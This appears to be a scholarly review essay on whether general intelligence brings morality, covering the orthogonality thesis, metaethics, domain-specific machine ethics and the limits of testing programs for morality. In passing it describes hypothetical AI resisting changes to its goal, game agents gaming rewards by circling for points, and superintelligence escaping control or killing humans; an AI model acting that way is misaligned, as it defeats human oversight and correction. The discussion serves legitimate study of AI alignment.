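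Armstrong begins with idealised agents. Designers can turn any measurable goal into a signal that rewards an agent for achieving it. AIXI, a theoretical agent described by Marcus Hutter, maximises any such signal as well as any agent could, up to a finite constant, whether the reward is for making paperclips or curing malaria. So in theory there is a supremely intelligent agent for every measurable goal.

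No computer could run AIXI, because it is incomputable. Armstrong therefore imagines a super-agent like AIXI that has some goal G and sets out to design a machine that would pursue G efficiently and, unlike the super-agent, could exist in our world. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G even this designer would fail, and so would a human society that badly wanted to build such a machine and had a million years and huge resources to do it.

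The AIXI step follows almost directly from defining intelligence as efficiency. The super-agent step shows only how much someone must claim in order to disagree, which isn't strictly a proof. Armstrong's argument depends more on his claims about machines that people could build.

Some designs for human-level AI store the goal separately, so a programmer could simply replace it. Neural networks do not, so Armstrong points instead to the variety of human motives. Humans include saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and if people can build human-level AI at all, they can probably build one with any goal that some human has had. They could then extend the range by using threats, since someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A program could combine a capable agent that cares about its own survival with a simple subroutine set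 to erase it unless the work gets done. The whole program would then pursue whatever the subroutine measures.

For superhuman AI, Armstrong distinguishes two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail. "Incompleteness" means that humans could never build superintelligences with some large classes of goals. "Convergence" means that every superintelligence they built would end up with one of a small set of goals. If convergence is true, designers with immoral goals will fail to pass these goals on, even if they foresee this and do all they can to prevent it. Armstrong considers this very unlikely, but admits that the argument against incompleteness is weaker.

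Armstrong's best argument seems to be about what convergence would imply for an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI queries the oracle about what each of its options would lead to and picks the best one for G. Together they amount to a superintelligence with goal G, so if no such superintelligence is possible, neither is the oracle. A believer in convergence could reply that a moral oracle would refuse to help. But then nobody could ever build a superhuman forecaster that lacked moral aims, which is hard to believe, because accurate forecasts are useful for any aim, moral or not.

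Armstrong sets aside the question of whether there are moral truths, and says that the results do not "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, but do make it more likely.

### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis is about which agents are possible, and a possible kind of agent can be very rare. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis as the claim that high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a system has any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the moral good. This leaves open how often intelligent systems will have such goals.

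*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from "an unfriendly AI is possible" to "it is likely", and sometimes to "intelligence and goals have nothing to do with each other". In one poll its author ran, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are at most extremely weakly related. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. The samples are tiny, but the confusion is understandable, since many people read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated".

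Bostrom doesn't think goals and intelligence will be unrelated in practice, and expects simple goals such as counting sand to be easier to build in than human values. The forum post gives reasons for more hope. Nearly all developers want machines that don't harm people, so most AGIs may be harmless if such machines are not much harder to build than others. A machine might also be unable to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility.

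So the thesis shows that AGI could lack morality, but not that P(M | A), the chance of general morality given AGI, is low.

### Bostrom's two claims of 2003

Nine years before he named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of cognition. If moral questions have correct answers that people reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a superintelligence would answer them more accurately than people do. People could also ask it how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it.

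The other view was that designers would still have to choose the machine's original motivations, and that the whole human future may depend on their choice. Bostrom thought it perfectly possible that a superintelligence's only goal would be to make paperclips, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal.

The two views are compatible once we distinguish analytical from practical moral competence. Greater intelligence would improve the machine's understanding of moral reasons, but its disposition to act on them would have a different source.

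Bostrom also thought that a good disposition would last. A friend who cares about you doesn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you, because that would be bad by the friend's present standards. The same reasoning implies that a bad goal would last too. However, Bostrom applies it only to an agent with a definite top goal, and observes that humans have competing drives and perhaps no top goal. Developers don't write a single top goal into today's language models, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them.

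### The case for convergence

The case for expecting morality from AGI starts from the idea that ethics is a matter of cognition. If there are moral truths and reason can find them, a better reasoner should find more of them, as it would in mathematics. An AGI built to make paperclips would then recognize that they aren't worth a human life, and would presumably stop making them, as a human normally would.

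History offers some weak support for the idea that intelligence brings morality. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Armstrong gives two counterexamples, the Nazi physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither list is a representative sample, and many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and in danger, so their leaving is poor evidence of special moral insight.

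The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung reports, suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features may depend on each other. If so, engineers could not easily remove the moral ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because intelligence evolved to serve organisms' needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it values. That seems true of animals, but even if intelligence always comes with some values, they might not be moral ones. A cuckoo's intelligence, for example, serves needs that include pushing other chicks out of the nest.

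There is better evidence that intelligent machines can understand morality. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly. The model refused and gave sound moral reasons. The paper concludes that nobody should assume without argument that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality.

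Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best at answering moral questions, but argues that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and a machine could write excellent ethics papers without caring about their conclusions.

### Whether a general intelligence would revise its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that a machine needs general intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more, to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis is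 about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

Humans can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with all human abilities should be able to do so too. A purely instrumental machine might lack this ability, but it might also be much less dangerous. A chess program, for example, can beat any human without considering anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a program that can think about that couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

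Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from having reason to accept it. To decide whether another goal would be better, the machine needs a standard. If it cares only about winning at Go, it will judge goals by how many wins they would lead to, and will usually keep the one it has. It may know that killing people causes suffering, but this gives it no reason to stop. Häggström does describe a case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its goal, but only for the sake of its paperclips, which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy unless the maximiser starts to care about ecosystems instead.

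This reply shows that the ability to reflect isn't enough to make a machine moral. But it assumes that a general intelligence judges every new goal by its existing one, and Häggström admits that the reasoning here is a bit circular. It isn't clear that people judge new goals this way. So Müller and Cannon are right that the orthogonality thesis, understood as a claim about instrumental skill, doesn't settle what a machine with a human-like ability to reflect would do.

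### Petersen's route from paperclips to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show how such reflection could lead even a paperclip maximiser to ethics. The goal "maximise paperclips" is badly underspecified. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper, or clips that nobody is left alive to use. Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn what its final goal is. It has no deeper goal to judge the answers by, so it must look for coherence, the best overall fit among its possible goals, its plans and its beliefs about the world.

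Coherence requires an agent to cooperate with its future self. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so it has to treat its successors' goals as continuous with its own. Petersen thinks the same reasoning applies to its predecessors, including its human designers. For example, the designers of a paperclip-making machine wanted paperclips for holding paper, so the machine would aim to make useful ones. The designers' goals are also connected to other people's, so the machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

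The step back to the designers is the least convincing, because an heir can know exactly what a grandfather wanted for the farm and sell it anyway. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee decency either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Simple goals are also an exception. If programmers could define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and Petersen grants that we might still be in serious trouble. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* raises the possibility that a superintelligence would be unable to act because of conflicts between the goals it might adopt.

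Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent. Developers might also succeed in giving good goals to superintelligences that wouldn't be ethical automatically. If they succeeded in half of those cases, the total chance of a moral superintelligence would be about 65 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5).

### Two questions in metaethics

Müller and Cannon consider two ways to rescue the argument that AI is dangerous. The first is that no goal is really better than any other, so a machine that reflects on its goals has nothing to discover. The second is that a machine might discover what is right and still not be motivated to do it. These correspond to two old questions in metaethics, the study of what morality is.

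Moral realism holds that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Motivational internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists think that a person can make the judgement and feel no pull at all. The answers combine in four ways:

| | Moral judgement necessarily motivates | Moral judgement need not motivate |
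|---|---|---|
| **There are moral truths** | A capable enough AGI tends towards moral conduct | An AGI may know what is right and not do it |
| **There are no moral truths** | An AGI is moved by its moral judgements, but nothing makes different AGIs agree | An AGI may understand human moralities without sharing any |

Suppose developers give an AGI the sole goal of cutting a hospital's costs, and it works out that sending dying patients home early would save money. If realism and internalism are both true, the AGI can discover that this would be wrong, and its judgement gives it a motive to refrain. If realism is true and internalism is false, it may make the same discovery and still send the patients home. Bostrom's 2003 position fits the second combination most easily.

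If internalism is true without realism, an AGI that sincerely condemns the plan has a motive against it. But another company's AGI might just as sincerely approve, and neither would be mistaken about a moral fact. A machine's morality would depend on its makers and its training. If both views are false, the AGI could accurately describe what nurses and families would think of the plan without those descriptions affecting what it did.

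The table leaves out an important possibility, which is that being a coherent agent already commits one to morality. Christine Korsgaard and other philosophers in the tradition of Kant hold this view, and it is disputed whether it counts as realism. If they are right, AGIs might converge without discovering any independent moral facts. But a 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog points out that only rational agents with conscious goals and plans would converge in this way, and a machine could be extremely effective without being such an agent.

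Of the four combinations, only realism with internalism predicts that AGI would bring morality with it, and even that prediction needs further assumptions. Häggström uses "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that there are moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Many internalists accept much less. Some think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and many think other motives can outweigh moral ones. On the latter view, the AGI in the hospital might feel some reluctance and still cut costs.

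In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited by Dung, about 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two answers were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

Dung also argues that even strong internalism would give no protection. A professor of moral philosophy might know all the arguments and be completely unmoved by them. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is only using moral words, not making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that called killing wrong and then killed everyone. Dung's argument seems right, and it greatly weakens the case for convergence. To rule out such a machine,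 one would have to show that intelligence brings genuine moral judgement, including the motivation to act on it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

An AGI that converged on the moral truth might still not be good for humans. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's 2014 book in which hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter, is true. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement of matter for this purpose, so the machine would kill us all despite having artificial general morality.

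Convergence could also be partial. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. Under the orthogonality thesis the goal could settle almost anywhere, while under the Tall Order it could settle at only one point. If there are several such points, developers would need to find out which are good and give the machine a starting goal near one of those.

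For an AGI that only matches humans, the case for convergence is weaker still. Philosophers have reflected on ethics for a very long time, but they still disagree about which moral theory is best, as *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) points out. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers it unlikely that most people will come to recognise and pursue what is good, even with superintelligent advice.

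### How machines get their goals

Dung also looks for evidence in how developers train machines. Most of the leading systems learn at least partly by reinforcement, adjusting their behaviour to maximise a reward that developers specify. Training can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, because the points didn't quite match what the designers wanted. For Dung, the reward corresponds to a final goal and skill at earning it corresponds to intelligence, so the two vary independently, much as the orthogonality thesis says.

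This is some of the most concrete evidence for the thesis, but it depends on treating a goal as no more than a pattern in behaviour. It also comes largely from games, and Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whichever reward it is trained on. If only certain rewards produce general intelligence, then intelligence does limit which goals a system can have.

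Those rewards might encourage a machine to understand and cooperate with people, and it could then be decent in most of its dealings. But con artists also understand people and cooperate with them as long as it benefits them. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider whether intelligence could improve a machine's conduct because good behaviour served its other goals, because it had a lasting benevolent disposition, or because it came to value human welfare for its own sake. They conclude that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless designers deliberately work for it.

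## The view that machine morality should be built for particular domains

If intelligence doesn't bring morality with it, people have to build morality into machines. Most who have tried have worked on one kind of decision at a time. Some saw this as a starting point. Others think machine ethics should stay within particular domains, because a general-purpose moral agent is infeasible or unnecessary.

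### Early systems

Around 2000, Susan and Michael Anderson set out to show that a computer could represent ethics and calculate with it. *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which a machine would learn from cases on which ethicists agree, rather than copy human behaviour, which is often bad, or follow a fixed ranking of laws.

Their program MedEthEx (2006), written with Chris Armen, dealt with a single dilemma, in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored each option from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. An ethicist supplied the right answer for some training cases, and the program searched for a rule that fitted them all.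 Only 18 cases were possible under this scheme, and four were enough to produce a rule that also gave the right answer in the other 14. Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or seriously violate the duty to do good.

GenEth (2014), short for "general ethical dilemma analyzer", extended the method to other domains. An ethicist describes cases, names the features that matter and says which action is better. For a car that assists its driver, the features include staying in lane and preventing imminent harm. GenEth then searches for a principle that fits the verdicts, and if two verdicts contradict each other, the ethicist has to resolve the conflict. To test the results, the Andersons put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the system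 88 per cent of the time. The procedure is general, but each principle it produces covers only the domain that the ethicists described.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor checks each strike that the rest of the robot proposes against constraints taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. It allows a strike only if no constraint forbids it and the orders require it. It then looks for a weapon and an aiming point that keep harm to civilians proportionate. In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from firing on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. Arkin hoped that such robots would behave better than soldiers, who sometimes loot and rape.

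All of these systems relied on users or other components for the facts. MedEthEx did not work out whether a patient was confused, because its user entered that information. The governor could block a strike on a cemetery, but other parts of the robot had to recognise the cemetery and tell a fighter from a mourner. If moral knowledge is mostly ordinary knowledge, these programs lacked most of it. They also had little practical use. Alan Winfield, writing with Poulsen and colleagues in 2019, knew of only a handful of explicit ethical agents, all laboratory prototypes.

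### Reasons to stay narrow

Stenseke argues for keeping some of this narrowness, even if it reflects the limits of old technology. He thinks engineers should build moral machines "bottom-up", with attention to the moral and non-moral sides of the human practices in which the machines will work. On a hospital ward, that means knowing when tablets are due, who can overrule whom, and what a nurse writes down after a refusal. A designer who starts from a theory such as utilitarianism still has to learn all of this. A hospital can also compare a robot's decisions with those of its best nurses, but there are no acknowledged experts to compare with a machine meant for "almost any situation".

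Some practices have also agreed on their principles. Medical ethics in many countries uses four: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) argues that this agreement makes medicine a promising field for a machine that advises on moral decisions and leaves the final choice to a human. Medicine also has large numbers of patient records and trained clinical ethicists who could help design the machine. Doctors often have to decide quickly and without full information, and many have no ethicist to consult.

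Liu and colleagues are much more doubtful about a general adviser. They examine a proposal by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu for software that would tell people what to do based on their declared values, within a few basic limits set by experts. Even simple limits have exceptions. "Avoid all violence" gives the wrong advice to someone who could tackle an armed attacker, and "avoid racial discrimination" may conflict with a user's wish to favour minority-owned shops. People's values also shift with the situation, which Liu and colleagues regard as a useful feature of human thought that the adviser shouldn't try to remove. The adviser would therefore have to learn how each person weighs different considerations in every situation where they might use it. Such a system, they suggest, may as well count as a form of AGI.

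Supporters of domain-specific machine morality therefore reach a conclusion close to the dependence argument, though they start from narrow systems. A moral adviser for one profession might not need the general intelligence that an adviser for everything would need.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the medical version has problems too. IBM's Watson, which recommended cancer treatments, gave some unsafe advice, and IBM shelved the project in 2020. Watson ranked treatments only by how long patients would survive free of disease, so it couldn't allow for a patient who cared more about something else. A moral adviser would have to balance four principles, which is harder. It could learn from past decisions, but only if those decisions were good, and Liu and colleagues wouldn't trust a police adviser that had learned from the history of American policing. Doctors who rely on the machine may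 also lose their own moral skills.

Agreement on principles therefore doesn't settle every case. Doctors may agree that autonomy and health both matter and still disagree about what to do when a patient refuses his tablets. MedEthEx needed ethicists' verdicts because its list of duties doesn't determine which duty takes priority. A narrow domain offers a manageable number of such conflicts and a group of people with some authority to resolve them.

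Adam Poulsen's design for an autonomous wheelchair shows what a modest form of domain-specific machine morality might look like. The chair has sensors that stop it before it hits anything. It can also decide to let an impatient user take over the steering, because independence matters to that person. If the user is about to run into someone, the chair takes back control. The chair makes a real moral decision, but that decision can't do much damage because the safety system always has priority.

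### Graff's argument against full moral competence

These reasons are mostly practical, but Joris Graff's *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024) offers a more principled one. Graff draws on philosophers influenced by Aristotle, including John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who think that moral competence depends on moral sensitivity, the practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter morally and how. They also accept uncodifiability, the claim that nobody can write morality down in full as a set of rules.

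Teasing a friend, for example, is usually affectionate, but on the day of her father's funeral it would usually be cruel. Yet teasing from her brother might be the one thing that helps her get through the afternoon. One can add exceptions to the rule "don't tease the bereaved", and then exceptions to those, but someone who knows her does not use such a list and could not complete one.

The first half of Graff's argument is that machines that follow fixed rules are too rigid, because situations keep arising with combinations of features that the rules don't mention. Arvan, in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, gives an example from the film *I, Robot*. A robot can save only one of two people after a car crash, and it rescues a grown man and lets a child die because the man's chance of survival is slightly higher. Arvan thinks any principle would lead to results like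 this if the machine had to interpret it strictly. Allowing looser interpretation creates another problem, as when the film's central computer decides that its duty to protect humans requires it to enslave them.

The second half is about machines that learn from examples. Any set of examples can be continued in many ways. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two, writes 996, 998, 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008, believing he is still doing the same thing. Human pupils rarely do this, because they share a "form of life" with their teachers. They have similar needs, reactions and activities, and so a similar sense of what counts as the same. Graff argues that a machine lacks this background, so it may generalise from moral examples in ways its teachers would not expect. For example, a robot that has watched nurses lower their voices around dying patients might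 conclude that it should whisper to anyone in bed.

Graff concludes that machines are unlikely to have full moral competence. If Graff is right, artificial general morality is also unlikely, because a general-purpose agent has to handle the situations that rules don't cover and where examples are misleading.

The first half seems convincing as an objection to rulebooks. The second identifies a risk whose size depends on the learner. Even Wittgenstein's pupil might not make the mistake. The main question is whether a machine can learn enough of the human sense of similarity without living a human life. Language models are the obvious test because they learn from an enormous written record of human life.

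Arvan is more hopeful than Graff, although they describe similar difficulties. Arvan agrees that machines that learn from people may copy and magnify human wrongdoing. But people interpret moral principles sensibly, and Arvan thinks they do it by imagining different possible pasts and futures and by negotiating with one another. These are general mental abilities, so a machine that had them might interpret morality better than people do. On this view, the way to correct a narrow machine's moral mistakes is to make its intelligence more general.

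Graff still allows that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. An office that awards housing benefit is a plausible example. Some rigidity is desirable there because the office should apply the same published criteria to everyone, and a clerk who responded to each applicant's unique qualities would soon face accusations of favouritism. If the machine generalises badly, an applicant can point to the criteria and appeal.

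This exception covers only part of medicine. It fits allocating kidneys from a waiting list fairly well, but not deciding how to speak to a frightened patient about his tablets, even though medicine has an agreed set of principles. So people who favour narrow machines may disagree about which domains are suitable.

### The cost of moral calculation

Even with perfect rules, a machine might not have time to apply them. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* examines how many steps a computer needs to solve the problems involved in applying moral theories.

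The paper introduces the difficulty with a salad bar, where ingredients that taste good separately can be disgusting together. A care robot planning a night's work has the same problem when the value of each task depends on which others it does. Waking a patient for a blood test, for example, undoes the benefit of keeping the corridor quiet. The robot therefore can't score the tasks one by one. If it considers every way to combine *n* tasks, it must compare 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. With 30 tasks that is 1,073,741,823, which takes 34 years at one per second. A computer that checks a billion per second would finish 50 tasks in 13 days, but 70 tasks would take it about 37,000 years.

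Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than *n*ᶜ, where *n* is the size of the input and *c* is a constant. Checking every combination takes far more steps. For many problems of finding the best combination, nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds, and none exists if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

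According to the paper, every major type of moral theory runs into such difficulties. A machine that judges actions by their consequences has to compare many possible plans, work out what causes what, and cope with facts it can't observe. One that follows general rules has to interpret them and predict how other agents will respond. One that learns to be virtuous may need an unmanageable number of examples. Some of these problems can't be solved by any algorithm, and the paper concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

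Artificial general morality doesn't require perfection, though. People also have limited time and memory, and good people settle for decisions that are good enough. The results imply that engineers will face a trade-off between the best decision and a quick one, which matters a great deal for something like a self-driving ambulance. But they don't rule out a machine that does as well as a thoughtful person in almost any situation.

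They do not clearly favour narrow machines either. Restricting the domain can reduce the number of options and let engineers look for shortcuts that work there. But a problem's difficulty depends on how many options interact, which has little to do with how many areas of life the machine covers. Scheduling operations fairly in a single hospital may be far harder to compute than deciding whether to return a lost wallet, keep a promise or tell a friend the truth.

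### Whether a test could identify moral programs

An argument from the theory of computation implies that no test can determine, for every program, whether it is moral. Ideally, a hospital buying a moral machine would have such a test to confirm that the machine is moral.

The argument starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses the algorithm to check whether that program would stop when given its own code. D would then run forever if the program would stop, and stop if it wouldn't. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

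Rice's theorem generalises this. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. If being moral is a non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program is moral.

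Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn the result into a moral dilemma. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software for a railway switch. A robot guard should release her if the software is safe, and detain her if any input would make the software send a trolley into a group of workers. The robot can read the whole program, and the scenario involves no chance, so there is a right answer. Englert and colleagues prove that no robot can find it in every case, even if the engineer truthfully promises that her software always finishes quickly.

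The proof uses switch software built from an arbitrary program B. Given an input *n* characters long, the software runs B for *n* steps and diverts the trolley towards the workers only if B has stopped by then. It always finishes in a time roughly proportional to *n*. But there is an input on which it kills the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

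Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem here. A self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board might have less than a second to avoid going over a cliff. Two programs might choose the same manoeuvre, one in a millisecond and the other after a week. If only the fast one is moral, then being moral depends on how a program computes its answers as well as on what they are, so it isn't a purely semantic property and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox concludes that the question stays open until someone defines "moral" more exactly.

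Fox seems to be right about Rice's theorem, but a general test is probably still impossible. Suppose some program counts as moral and has a little time to spare. Someone could add the trick from the switch software, so that the program does something atrocious if B stops within *n* steps. The altered program is still fast, and it is moral only if B never stops. If one atrocity on one possible input disqualifies a program, a test that worked for all programs would again solve the halting problem. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state they can reach, but for any interesting machine that would take impossibly long.

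*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws too much from these results. It argues from the halting problem that machines can't be moral, because the only way to find out whether a computation will reach an answer is to run it. That is true of computations in general, but designers can restrict the ones a machine uses. They can set a time limit, after which the machine takes a safe default action or calls a human. People also don't know in advance whether their own deliberations will reach a conclusion.

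The results also don't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. Fox stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but leaves open whether the matter can be settled for a given program. For instance, a program with no loops or repetition will clearly stop. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. The work of proving then falls to the programmer, who can choose a design that makes the proof possible. A railway could refuse any switch software that came without a proof. It would reject some harmless programs, but it wouldn't mistake a deadly one for safe and install it.

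Such a proof is only as good as the specification. The designer of a tablet dispenser can write "never give more than the prescribed dose" and prove that the program obeys. The specification for a general-purpose moral agent would have to cover almost any situation, and if morality is uncodifiable, nobody can write it. This difference supports the domain view. Undecidability alone does not, because the theorems apply to switch software as much as to AGI.

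### Safe machines instead of moral ones

A limit on the dose is a safety feature, and an ordinary engineer would include one without thinking about machine ethics. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that machines need nothing more than this. People have always made dangerous tools acceptable by adding safety features, such as guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors, or by restricting where the tools are used, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently.

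Even if a machine is complex or works in a morally sensitive place, these critics don't think it needs to reason about ethics. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, couldn't predict its next move, but this was harmless because it could only play Go. A therapy dog in a care home needs to be gentle and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The critics also worry that the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them. They would call such machines "safe robots" and want a moratorium on selling any robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

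In *Responses to a Critique*, Fabio Fossa describes a robot that feeds a very weak patient whose judgement is still sound. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot keeps feeding her, carefully and without hurting her. Many people would think this is wrong, even though the robot is perfectly safe. The Andersons point out that the right action can even involve some harm, as when a robot knocks a child over to stop him running in front of a car.

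One of Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples seems to count against them. They describe an elderly man who asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine, to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do. But the robot has to either bring the wine or not. If it can't consider who is asking and why, its designers have already made that decision for every user, including those they know nothing about. That may be acceptable for wine, but it is less acceptable for the patient who has stopped eating, because the answer should depend on her.

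The case for building machine morality for particular domains is strongest where designers can foresee the moral questions and settle them in advance, as they can for many useful machines. But it depends on being able to restrict the context in which a machine is used.

### Machines without a fixed domain

Erica Neely expects AGIs to end up in many kinds of situations and doubts that people can keep restricting the context in which AI operates, as they did with AlphaGo. Neely describes a spectrum of machines from toasters to true artificial intelligence. Anyone who denies that artificial moral agents are coming must believe that development will stop somewhere along this spectrum. Neely finds this implausible because people have already started and tend to keep going.

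Neely also thinks that van Wynsberghe and Robbins apply a double standard. Society deals with unpredictable people by locking up those who do serious wrong, not by confining everyone as a precaution, and Neely questions why complex machines should be treated differently. This comparison is less persuasive. People have long experience of other people and much less of a new kind of machine, so caution about the first few seems reasonable.

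Predicting that such machines will be developed doesn't show that building them would be wise. Winfield thinks explicit ethical agents are not inevitable, and governments could forbid general-purpose machines in some settings. But once a machine has general abilities, leaving out morality looks like a poor way to make it safe. Alejandro Rosas thinks it would be unwise to create a machine that can learn how people harm one another without also teaching it that harm is bad. The alternative is to prevent the machine from acting at all, which might not be technically possible.

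Neely and Rosas were writing about machines with human-level general intelligence, but Neely's reply also applies to a general-purpose assistant that falls well short of this. An assistant that drafts letters, books flights and answers questions about anything has no domain for its designers to study, because its users decide what it deals with and can change the subject at any time.

A company could try to confine a general-purpose assistant to one domain. Suppose a pharmacy chain offers customers such an assistant and instructs it to discuss only the products on sale. A customer asks how many of a certain painkiller would be fatal. The restriction allows the question, because the painkiller is on sale. The customer might be a mother who has just found her toddler with an open bottle and needs to know at once whether to call an ambulance, or someone thinking of suicide. Designers can still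 build in a proven limit on the doses the assistant recommends, but that limit won't help it work out which of these people it is talking to.

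## The view that general moral competence is already appearing in language models

Assistants like the pharmacy's run on language models, which often give sensible answers to moral questions, whatever the subject. In the 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar argues that such models are already much closer to moral competence than most people believe, although nobody designed them as moral machines.

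### Lazar's change of mind

In 2019 Lazar had a small grant to study AI and moral skill, but the systems of the time performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed unattainable. Until about the middle of 2022, he mostly considered the technical field of machine ethics a waste of time. Some researchers were translating Kant's categorical imperative into programming languages, and others were training software on people's judgments about trolley problems. None of these systems could perceive a situation well enough to identify what was morally important in it.

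When chatbots that could follow instructions appeared, Lazar's first conversations with ChatGPT were all about moral cases, and he later began to test models systematically. He now thinks the leading models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He suggests asking the best available model about a personal dilemma or a public policy, and predicts that its answer will nearly always be more sensible than most people's. As further evidence, he points out that models decide which requests from millions of users to answer and which to deflect.

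Neither observation is strong evidence of general moral competence without tests. A fluent answer can impress readers and still be wrong, and developers specifically train models to refuse certain requests, so skill at refusing may not extend to other moral tasks.

Lazar wants models to have general moral competence because no list of rules can cover every situation that versatile agents will meet. People could review every decision, but then there would be little point in having agents. Developers could also keep each agent narrow, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins would like. Lazar accepts that this is possible but thinks it would waste much of the agents' value and get harder as they become more capable.

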